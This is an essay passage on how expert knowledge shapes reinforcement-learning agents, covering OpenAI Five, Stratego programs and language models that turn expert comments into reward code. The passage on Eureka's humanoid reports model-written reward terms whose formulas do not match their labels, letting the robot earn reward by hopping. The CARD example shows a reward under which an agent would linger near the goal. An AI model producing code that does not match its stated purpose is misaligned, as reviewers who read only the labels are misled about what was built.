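Berner and colleagues tested how much the detailed reward mattered by training a small-scale version whose reward depended only on whether it won or lost. It reached a TrueSkill rating of 155, well above the rating of about 105 for a bot the team had written by hand, but it learned far more slowly than an agent with the full reward. The team's knowledge therefore saved a lot of computation, though an agent could learn to play competently without it. The version that beat OG was rated 254, and the test doesn't show whether the simpler reward would have been enough to reach that level.

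Scripts still bought the agent's items, with random variations during training based on what people usually buy. Berner and colleagues thank one Dota player for guides and item builds, and another for a strategy for saving up for "buyback", which lets a dead character return at once. The researchers thought the agent might eventually play better without the scripts. But letting the agent make a decision itself was risky, because it might quickly learn never to use a new action and so never discover the rare occasions when that action helped.

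People's comments sometimes changed the task rather than the agent's skill at it. Each character originally had its own invulnerable courier to deliver items, so the agent could keep attacking without going home to heal. Many viewers said this didn't feel like real Dota. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), the team switched to one vulnerable courier per side shortly before the August matches, although it expected the agent to play worse for a while.

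The team used computation instead of expert advice to choose characters. It calculated the agent's predicted chance of winning in all 4.9 million possible match-ups, and a program used these predictions to pick characters. The agent rated the character Sniper highly, as people do, but rated Earthshaker low because it had trouble with one of that character's abilities. An expert's recommendation of Earthshaker could therefore have been bad advice for this agent, even if the character was a good choice in general.

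### Surgery

OpenAI kept changing the inputs, the network and the game while the agent was training. To avoid training from scratch after each change, the team used techniques it called surgery, which convert a trained network to a new design while keeping its skill.

Suppose one unit in the network calculates

*y* = 2*x*₁ − *x*₂

and an expert points out that the agent also needs to know *x*₃, the time until a useful object appears. The engineers add the new input with a weight of zero:

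*y* = 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 0 × *x*₃

The agent plays exactly as it did before, whatever the value of *x*₃. If the new input is useful, further training moves its weight away from zero.

Adding units inside the network takes more care. If all their weights were zero, the new units would be identical and training could not make them differ. The engineers therefore gave random weights to the connections leading into the new units and zeros to those leading out, so that the units did not affect the rest of the network at first. This did not work when they doubled the size of the network's memory, because the memory feeds back into itself. There they used small random weights, choosing the largest that did not noticeably lower the agent's rating.

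When the team moved control of buyback from a script to the agent all at once, the agent used it badly, and the rest of its strategy then adapted to games in which everyone misused buyback. The team got better results by introducing changes to the game in a small share of training games and slowly raising that share to 100 per cent.

Surgery was poor at removing inputs. Removing one that the network used would change its behaviour, so obsolete inputs stayed in place, fixed at constant values. The technique is therefore more useful to an expert who thinks the agent is missing something than to one who thinks it is paying attention to the wrong thing, as the Pong agents did when they relied on the opponent's paddle.

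The team performed more than twenty successful surgeries in ten months, and some others failed. One benefit of surgery was that the team could move the agent to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before the match against OG.

### Starting again

After that match, Berner and colleagues trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch with the final version of the game, inputs and network. Rerun's training used about 150 petaflop/s-days of computation, while the original agent had used about 770 by the OG match. One petaflop/s-day is the computation a machine does in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second. The figures count only the machines that adjusted the weights, which accounted for roughly 30 per cent of the cost.

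Rerun, trained from scratch with a fifth of the computation, won over 98 per cent of its games against the final OpenAI Five and was still improving when the team stopped it. The months of surgery on the original agent may not be the only reason it was weaker. The team had also experimented many times with its training settings and reversed some of the changes, while Rerun followed a simpler schedule based on what had worked.

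The team could not have trained Rerun first, because its design came out of those ten months of work. Nor could it sensibly have started again after every change. Twenty runs the size of Rerun would have used about

20 × 150 = 3,000 petaflop/s-days

or nearly four times as much as the original. This suggests repairing an agent while the team is still learning what to change, and training a fresh one when the design settles down. If full training is cheap, as with Electronic Arts' goalkeeper, which took a day at most, the team can start afresh much more often.

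Rerun also makes it harder to attribute OpenAI Five's success to computation alone. Both agents ended with the same design, but Rerun had it from the beginning, and this helped more than the original's additional computation. I think this is the project's best evidence that what people learn during development matters. It is much weaker evidence about outside experts, because most of the recorded changes were engineering work and Berner and colleagues do not trace them to particular reports.

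### Forty-two losses

For four days in April 2019, OpenAI let anyone play against OpenAI Five. The agent won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. It lost 42 games, to 29 teams.

The win rate overstates the agent's strength a little because people abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, some of them before the main game had begun. Without those games, the agent lost 42 of 4,117, or about 1 per cent, which is still remarkably few. The public had beaten the 2017 bot with several simple tricks.

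Twenty-nine teams won 42 games between them, so at least one team won more than once. The repeat wins could come from a repeatable exploit or just a very good team, and an engineer would want to replay those games to find out. But OpenAI had already announced that it was retiring the agent from competition, so there is no before-and-after test of what the agent could have learned from these losses.

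### Stratego with and without hand-made corrections

In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's rank normally stays hidden until it fights. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, which makes it very hard for a program to look ahead.

*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, a program that DeepMind trained by self-play without human games. Vincent de Boer, a co-author and former world champion, played against successive versions to look for weaknesses, and the team used what he found to improve the program.

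Several of the improvements were rules that adjusted the trained network's play. One removed moves to which the network gave a probability below 3 per cent. Some of these were blunders, and rare blunders matter in a long game. If a program has a 0.1 per cent chance of blundering on each move, the chance that it does so at least once in 1,000 moves is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

Another rule overstated how close the game was to a draw, which made the program less likely to stall. When the game was halfway to the limit on moves without an attack, the network received 0.75 instead of 0.5.

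A third correction helped the program keep track of what pieces had done. A Spy can capture the Marshal, the highest-ranking piece, if it attacks first. If a hidden piece could have attacked a known Marshal but didn't, the correction changed the network's input to rule out that the piece was a Spy. Perolat and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is sometimes wrong.

De Boer's games also showed that the program still made occasional obvious mistakes. The team added a check that looked two steps ahead and rejected any move that would leave the program clearly worse off, even under a favourable guess about the hidden pieces. The check affected fewer than 1.5 per cent of turns in the program's online matches.

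Perolat and colleagues compared DeepNash with a version that lacked both the memory rule and this check, and found no significant difference in win rate. They kept the two corrections because these seemed to prevent mistakes they had seen DeepNash make against people. They may well be right, since a copy of DeepNash would not have learned to provoke those mistakes, but de Boer's contribution remains unmeasured.

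Three years later, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ataraxos, which also learned by self-play. Before each move, it uses a second network to guess the hidden pieces, plays out possible continuations many times and adjusts its choice based on the results.

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games in training | About 5.5 billion | About 163 million |
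| Estimated training cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | Under $8,000 |
| Look-ahead in play | Two steps, to reject mistakes | 40 moves, counting both players' |
| Input layers describing the board and past moves | 82 | 487 |
| Demonstration games at a World Championship | 19 wins, 9 losses (2023) | 38 wins, 2 losses (2025) |

Ataraxos also played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player ever, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer had beaten DeepNash in 2023. DeepMind told Sokota and colleagues that DeepNash's code no longer works, so the two programs have never played each other.

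This supports half of Sutton's lesson, since a general combination of learning and search did better than a program patched with special rules. DeepNash's two-step check looks like a crude substitute for the search that Ataraxos performs on every move. But Ataraxos won even though it cost roughly one five-hundredth as much to train, so its success came from a better method, not more computation.

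Ataraxos's designers also used human knowledge. They gave the network far more hand-designed inputs than DeepNash had, including which pieces had threatened others, run away or protected a neighbour. One group of inputs records whether a piece has ever passed up a chance to attack an enemy piece of known rank. DeepNash's memory rule used much the same clue, but the DeepNash team decided what the clue meant, while Ataraxos had to learn it from the results of its games.

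It is often better to give the agent an expert's observation as an input, because the observation can be useful even if the expert's rule of thumb has many exceptions. A strong player may be right that a declined attack reveals something, without knowing how often the inference fails or when an opponent is bluffing.

The Ataraxos team also used training to deal with dawdling. It trained the program under a rule that ended the game in a draw after 100 moves without a battle. The limit in the program's matches was 200, but training with the shorter limit worked better.

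Sokota and colleagues think a network that learned directly from the history of the game could be stronger, given enough computation. Such a network might not need the hand-designed inputs, as Sutton would predict. Their published ablations remove parts of the learning method, such as the gradual reduction in learning rate, but not these inputs, so it is unclear how much the inputs contribute.

### Why the experts' share is rarely known

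Teams usually change several things at once. OpenAI's claim about eight times the computation is an example. Between August 2018 and April 2019, the agent's experience of the game grew by a factor of only 4.5, from about 10,000 years to 45,000. Much of the remaining increase in computation probably came from a larger network, which needs more computation for each training step. The team enlarged the network three days after the second August loss, and over the following months it also added inputs, items and actions. The comparison therefore includes design changes as well as longer training. GT Sophy's rematch has the same problem.

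Large projects have little incentive to separate the effect of expert feedback from the effects of self-play and computing power. Berner and colleagues write that they settled many details, including some large ones, without full ablations because each experiment was so expensive. A team that is convinced it has found a fault normally wants to fix it in every copy of the agent, which leaves no unfixed copy to train for comparison.

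Small improvements are hard to tell from chance, even when a comparison exists. Berner and colleagues trained four small-scale agents with identical settings, and the agents' ratings typically varied by about 2 TrueSkill points. An improvement of that size from one expert-guided repair in a single run could easily be luck.

Researchers also tend not to record how experts helped. Sokota and colleagues thank three people for playtesting, feedback and other assistance, and Berner and colleagues thank their Dota advisers, but readers can't tell from an acknowledgement which suggestions changed the program. Even a complete record wouldn't show whether the engineers would soon have found the same faults themselves.

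Taylor accepts that questions about human involvement are hard to evaluate and suggests case studies alongside tests of particular kinds of advice. A case study can trace a change in training back to an expert, as with Pajkatt's wand, but a control group is needed to show what would have happened without the expert.

### An experiment that would measure it

The team could make several groups of copies of one saved agent. One group would continue with self-play. For another, experts would report failures and engineers would use the reports to change the agent or its training. Every copy would get the same amount of computation, including whatever the engineers used on tests and failed repairs.

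A difference between these groups might still come from the engineers' extra work rather than the experts' knowledge. A third group would therefore get the same number of engineering hours, but its engineers would have to find failures from logs and automatic tests. Comparing this group with the one that received the experts' reports would show what the experts added.

The number of copies depends on how much training results vary. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference *d*, using the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance, each group needs about

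*n* = 16σ² / *d*²

copies, where σ is the typical variation between identical runs. If σ is 2 TrueSkill points, detecting a 2-point difference takes about 16 copies per group, while detecting a 4-point difference takes only 4. Comparing two groups of 16 would take 32 runs. At Rerun's scale that would mean 4,800 petaflop/s-days, over six times what OpenAI Five had used by the OG match.

Cheaper training makes such comparisons more realistic. Even if every run cost as much as training Ataraxos from scratch, 32 runs would cost about $256,000, less than a tenth of the lowest estimate of DeepNash's training cost. Robotics researchers can already make these comparisons because their training runs often take only hours. Luo and colleagues found that their robots did much worse without live corrections.

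The choice of opponents matters as much as the number of runs. Games between copies might not reveal the benefit, as may have happened with DeepNash's corrections. Experts who did not write any of the reports should try to beat all the agents, without knowing which copies used the reports. The copies should also play ordinary games, to check whether the repairs weakened them elsewhere.

The team would test Sutton's prediction by repeating the comparison with different amounts of computation. Suppose copies trained with reports reach a certain strength after 50 units of computation, and copies trained without them need 80. The reports would then save 30 units at that strength. If the copies without reports catch up as both groups get more training, the experts have mainly saved time. But self-play alone would never correct some weaknesses, such as the 2017 bot's inexperience with early magic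 wands.

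## Can a language model turn an expert's words into training?

When an expert says "it went too early", an engineer normally has to turn the remark into a change to the agent. Software can do some of this work. The agent doesn't need to understand language if another program can read the comment and convert it into something that affects training.

### English advice for simulated footballers

Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues tried this in *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice* (2004) using keepaway, a drill from simulated robot soccer in which three players try to keep the ball from two opponents. The player with the ball can hold it or pass to either teammate. For each option, the agent estimates how long its team will keep the ball, and usually picks the option with the highest estimate.

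One half of the project translated English into CLang, a formal language for coaching teams in the RoboCup competition. The researchers wrote English versions of 500 CLang statements, and a program learned translation rules from nine-tenths of them at a time. It translated about a third of new sentences perfectly and got most of the others mostly right. But a mostly correct translation can still be bad advice, for example if it names the wrong player to pass to.

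The other half gave CLang rules to the agent. Whenever a rule applied, the program added 2 to the agent's estimate for an action the rule recommended, or subtracted 2 from its estimate for an action the rule advised against. Suppose the agent's own estimates are 10 for holding and 11 for passing. A rule in favour of holding raises the estimate for holding to 12, so the agent holds. If this keeps turning out badly, the agent can learn a lower estimate for holding, which cancels the advice.

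The researchers tested four rules they had thought of while watching the players. Telling a player to hold the ball when no opponent was within 8 metres consistently helped, as did two rules about passing to unmarked teammates. A rule against passing along the edge of the pitch, where the ball easily runs out, sounds just as sensible but did not consistently help. Combinations of rules usually did worse than single rules, perhaps because rules that recommended different actions cancelled each other out.

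The researchers wrote the four rules in CLang themselves, so the experiments did not show that anyone could coach the players in English.

### From a comment to reward code

Language models made the translation much more flexible. In most recent systems, they turn the expert's words into a reward function:

1. An engineer gives the model a description of the task and a list of the quantities that the simulator can report. The prompt in *MLREF* (2026), for example, casts the model as "a reward engineer trying to write reward functions".
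2. The model writes the reward as a short program. If the program crashes in a quick test, the model tries again.
3. An agent trains on this reward.
4. An expert watches the agent and comments, or a program reports statistics from the training.
5. The model uses this feedback to edit the code, and the cycle returns to step 2.

In *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), the person commenting sees a video and a graph of the agent's progress, but no code. When the researchers asked for a simulated four-legged robot to lie down, it lay the wrong way up. They commented that its torso should be "top down, not bottom up", and the next agent did what they wanted.

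Comments also helped a robot arm learn to stack one cube on another. When the language model had first seen good reward code for a similar task, the arm's success rate rose from zero to almost 100 per cent within two rounds. Without that example, the first reward was worse and the comments helped less. The researchers wrote the comments themselves and tried only three initial rewards of each kind, so the results show that comments can help but are weak evidence of how much.

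Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, mostly replaced the comments with a score. GPT-4 wrote 16 rewards at a time, an agent trained on each, and a program measured how well each agent did the task. The model then received the best reward, along with a record of how its parts had changed during training, and wrote 16 more. Five rounds, with the whole search repeated five times, required

16 × 5 × 5 = 400 agents

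for each task. The final rewards matched or beat expert-written ones on 24 of 29 simulated robot tasks. This is impressive, but the search could check the true score after every attempt. An expert who wants an agent to move more naturally may have no such score to offer.

On several tasks, the researchers also started the search from an expert's reward, which worked better than using the expert's reward alone or running the usual search. They suggest that people know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them into a reward. The grid experiment by Booth and colleagues also suggests this.

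### Teaching a humanoid to run

Eureka can also work from comments alone. In one trial, researchers used it to teach a simulated humanoid to run. The first agent moved forward in squat jumps. After a comment, the next one waddled like a duck with its torso low, and the one after that hopped on one foot. The model then added a penalty for using the legs unequally but dropped its earlier penalty for a low torso, so the person commenting had to ask for it back. A large majority of 20 people preferred the final agent's gait to that of an agent from the automatic search, although the final agent ran a little slower.

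The published code shows that a formula can differ from its label. To make the legs alternate, the model rewarded

|*x*₁ − *x*₂|

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are two numbers it treated as the positions of the legs. A robot that always keeps one leg ahead of the other can earn this reward without ever alternating them, which may be one reason it hopped. The penalty for unequal use of the legs was

|*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1|

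This does not measure whether the two numbers are equal, because it is zero when both are 0.5 but also when one is 1 and the other is 0. Someone who read only the label beside each line would think the model had done as asked.

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, says that such code must compile, run and accurately reflect what the person meant. A computer can easily check the first two, but checking the third takes someone who can read the formula, or an expert who keeps watching the agents it produces.

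### Two edits to unlock a door

*A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes CARD, a system designed to reduce both human comments and unnecessary training. After an agent has trained, a program reports the agent's success rate, how much each part of the reward contributed, and details of a good run and a bad one.

One of CARD's tasks was to unlock a door with a robot arm. In its first reward, the language model named a term for orientation but never calculated it. In its first edit, the model removed this term, added one for rotation and changed the weights, but the agent did no better. The next report compared the rewards for successful and failed runs. In response, the model deleted the rotation term, added a bonus for closing the gripper and gave a large reward for completing the task. The success rate then rose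 considerably.

CARD can make this comparison before training another agent. It applies the new reward to recorded runs and checks whether successful runs score higher than failed ones. It compares the average reward per step because runs often end as soon as the agent succeeds, so successful runs tend to be short.

This saves time, but a bad reward can still pass. Suppose a successful run lasts 50 steps with an average reward of 0.8, and a failed one lasts 200 steps with an average of 0.5. The reward passes because 0.8 is more than 0.5. But the totals are

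50 × 0.8 = 40 for success and 200 × 0.5 = 100 for failure

and, ignoring discounting, the agent learns to maximise the total. It would do better to linger near the goal than to finish. A bonus of more than 60 for finishing would fix this, which shows why a large reward for success can matter so much.

On 10 of 12 tasks, CARD's agents did about as well as, or better than, agents trained on expert-written rewards. CARD also used only about 14,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) per task, compared with 663,000 for Eureka. A third edit helped on two difficult tasks, including the door, but considerably reduced performance on two others. An engineer should therefore keep the old reward until the new one has proved better.

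### Do human comments help?

The clearest comparison of human and automatic comments comes from Gran Turismo, the game GT Sophy learned to race in. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) asked a language model for an agent that would "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship".

In each of four rounds, the model wrote ten rewards. A filter discarded five, although it had too little data to be of much use, and agents trained on the other five. A second model compared the agents' driving and chose the best, and a person commented on it. The researchers ran this procedure ten times. They also ran ten times each a version that wrote only one reward per round and a version in which a language model supplied the comments.

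| Source of comments | Rewards written per round | Final agents with acceptable conduct | Final agents better than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 10 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Person | 1 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Language model | 10 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

An agent's conduct was acceptable if it spent no more time in contact with other cars or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy agents. To count as better than GT Sophy, it also had to finish higher on average in races against 19 of the game's built-in drivers.

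The gap between 10 and 3 well-behaved agents is unlikely to be due to chance. The other differences between the versions are small enough that chance could explain them. Human comments therefore seem to have kept the agents within the rules, but the experiment provides less evidence about whether the comments made them faster.

The automatic comments were also at a disadvantage because their prompt asked for an objective summary of the agent's behaviour, with no opinion on whether it was good or bad, while the person was free to criticise. A language model that was also free to criticise might have done better, and so might a newer one, since the experiment used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The second model agreed with people about which of two agents was better 74 per cent of the time, close to the 79 per cent rate at which people agreed with each other.

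All the human comments came from one of the researchers, who knew how reward functions work. A racing driver might have noticed more about the driving but written comments that were harder to turn into code. *PCGRLLM* (2025), which describes a similar system for agents that build game levels, found that specific feedback helped more than generic feedback. An expert who can say what is wrong and when it happens should therefore be more useful than one who just says the agent plays badly.

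The comparison between model-written and expert-written rewards is more mixed. Seven of the ten agents from the best version did not beat GT Sophy, whose reward people had refined over years. In *PCGRLLM*, human-written rewards worked better on tasks with several conditions, while model-written ones worked better on tasks that required spatial reasoning.

In Gran Turismo, the model's rewards had much the same components as GT Sophy's, such as progress, collisions and leaving the track. By changing only the weights, the researchers could make nearly all of the model's rewards agree almost perfectly with its most successful one. Choosing what to reward was apparently easier than choosing how to weight it. But when the researchers adjusted the weights of two poor rewards and trained new agents, one agent improved and the other gained places but had more collisions.

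### What the translation leaves to the engineer

These systems save the engineer from writing each reward by hand, and they let an expert's comment lead to several attempts instead of one. The attempts still take a lot of computing. GT Sophy's full training takes about ten days on one graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. The trial agents trained for a fifth as long, so four rounds of five agents took about

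4 × 5 × 2 = 40 days

of machine time, or eight days with five sets of machines. The chosen reward then needed a full training run. A search on Eureka's scale, with 400 trial agents, would take 800 days of machine time. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) tries to avoid such extensive searches by dividing a task into short subtasks that are easier to reward.

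An engineer must also list the quantities available to the model. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that they put effort into naming and explaining the variables. If an expert complains about something not on the list, the model can at best reward a substitute for it.

A more serious limit is that the language model edits only the reward. When GT Sophy spun at Sarthe, for example, the real cause was the switch between two policies. A language model told that the car had gone in too fast would probably have penalised speed and left the switch unchanged. With access to the logs and the training code, it could look for other causes, but these experiments did not test that.

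In Gran Turismo, each new agent's network started from scratch, so it had no old skills to forget. However, an edit to the code can undo an earlier correction, as happened with the humanoid's low torso. The engineer can guard against this by keeping a test for every comment and repeating all the tests after each edit. If the engineer saves time by continuing to train the old agent on the new reward, the agent may forget old skills.

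### Teaching the agent to take advice

Another approach is to teach the agent a small vocabulary. In *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation*, Watkins, Darrell and colleagues (2021) begin by training an agent whose reward depends on advice, unlike the 2017 Dota bot's.

The agent first learns a simple kind of advice, such as which direction to go, and earns reward for following it. This produces a policy

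*q*(action | situation, task, advice)

that chooses actions using the advice as well as the situation and the task. A coach can then use directions to guide the agent while the system also records a broader kind of advice, such as the next point to head for. By imitating these runs, a second policy learns to follow the broader advice without the directions.

The coach then guides the agent through a new task. From these runs, a final policy

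π(action | situation, task)

learns to choose the same actions without advice. This last step is the distillation, and it means that the coach can leave.

In one set of tests, the agent was a point moving through mazes, and a program acted as the coach. The table shows how often the final policy reached its target after 300,000 steps, along with results for agents that learned from demonstrations or by ordinary reinforcement learning.

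| Maze | Advice on the next point | Demonstrations | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 99% | 87% | 27% |
| 7 × 10 | 90% | 73% | 9% |
| 10 × 10 | 85% | 64% | 11% |
| 13 × 13 | 45% | 28% | 8% |

To compare effort, the researchers counted each piece of advice, each demonstrated action and each reward as one unit of supervision. Across the four mazes, the best kind of advice needed about an eighth as many units as demonstrations and less than a twentieth as many as reinforcement learning, even including the units used to teach the agent to follow advice. The comparison with reinforcement learning overstates the effort saved when a program calculates the reward, because no person spends time on those units. The comparison with demonstrations is more informative because a person has to provide both demonstrations and advice. One piece of advice, such as a point to head for, can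 replace many separate actions.

The researchers also had people coach agents for 30 minutes by clicking on the screen. In a grid world with doors and objects, the coached agents did slightly worse on average than agents trained on demonstrations. In the other test, people could not demonstrate how a simulated four-legged robot should walk, but they could click on where it should go. This may be the best use of the method, because experts can coach movements they cannot perform through the controls. Each condition had only two or three trials, so the results are only suggestive.

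Advice can also limit what the agent learns. With much more training, agents using ordinary reinforcement learning became almost perfect in two small mazes for the four-legged robot, while the coached agents stopped improving at a lower level. The final policy copies the guided one, so it can copy that policy's misunderstandings. The agents' vocabulary is also narrow. An agent that has learned "go to the yellow door" can't use "watch out for the early wand" unless someone has trained it to connect those words with wands and fights.

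### Following an instruction and learning from it

Some agents now take instructions in ordinary language. *A Survey on Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in Complex Environments* (Rashidi Laleh and Nili Ahmadabadi, 2024) describes a robot by Shi and colleagues that accepts verbal corrections during long tasks, and a driving agent by Wang and colleagues that responds to a person's voice. The laundry-folding robot from Physical Intelligence also receives its task as a written command.

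Following an instruction does not by itself change the agent's weights. If someone tells a robot to pick up a cup by the handle, it may do so and then grab the next cup by the rim, because the instruction is no longer in its input.

One way to make the correction last is to store the sentence and give it to the robot again whenever it handles a cup. This is quick, easy to undo and does not overwrite other skills. But some part of the system has to recognise when the sentence applies, and stored instructions can conflict, as the advice to the keepaway players apparently did. An instruction also can't supply a skill the agent lacks. For example, telling a goalkeeper to dive sooner won't help much if it can't yet predict where the shot is going.

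The alternative is to train the robot on its corrected behaviour, as in advice distillation. It may then learn to use the handle without a reminder, but this requires more training and risks harming its other skills.

A third possibility is to change which actions the agent can take. Rashidi Laleh and Nili Ahmadabadi report that Van and colleagues used comments from non-experts to remove or modify actions that had led to failure. The change lasts, but if an action is removed completely, the agent can't use it even where it would be the right choice.

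Following instructions during coaching is therefore poor evidence that a robot has learned anything. A better test is to put it in the same situation later, without the instruction, and see what it does.
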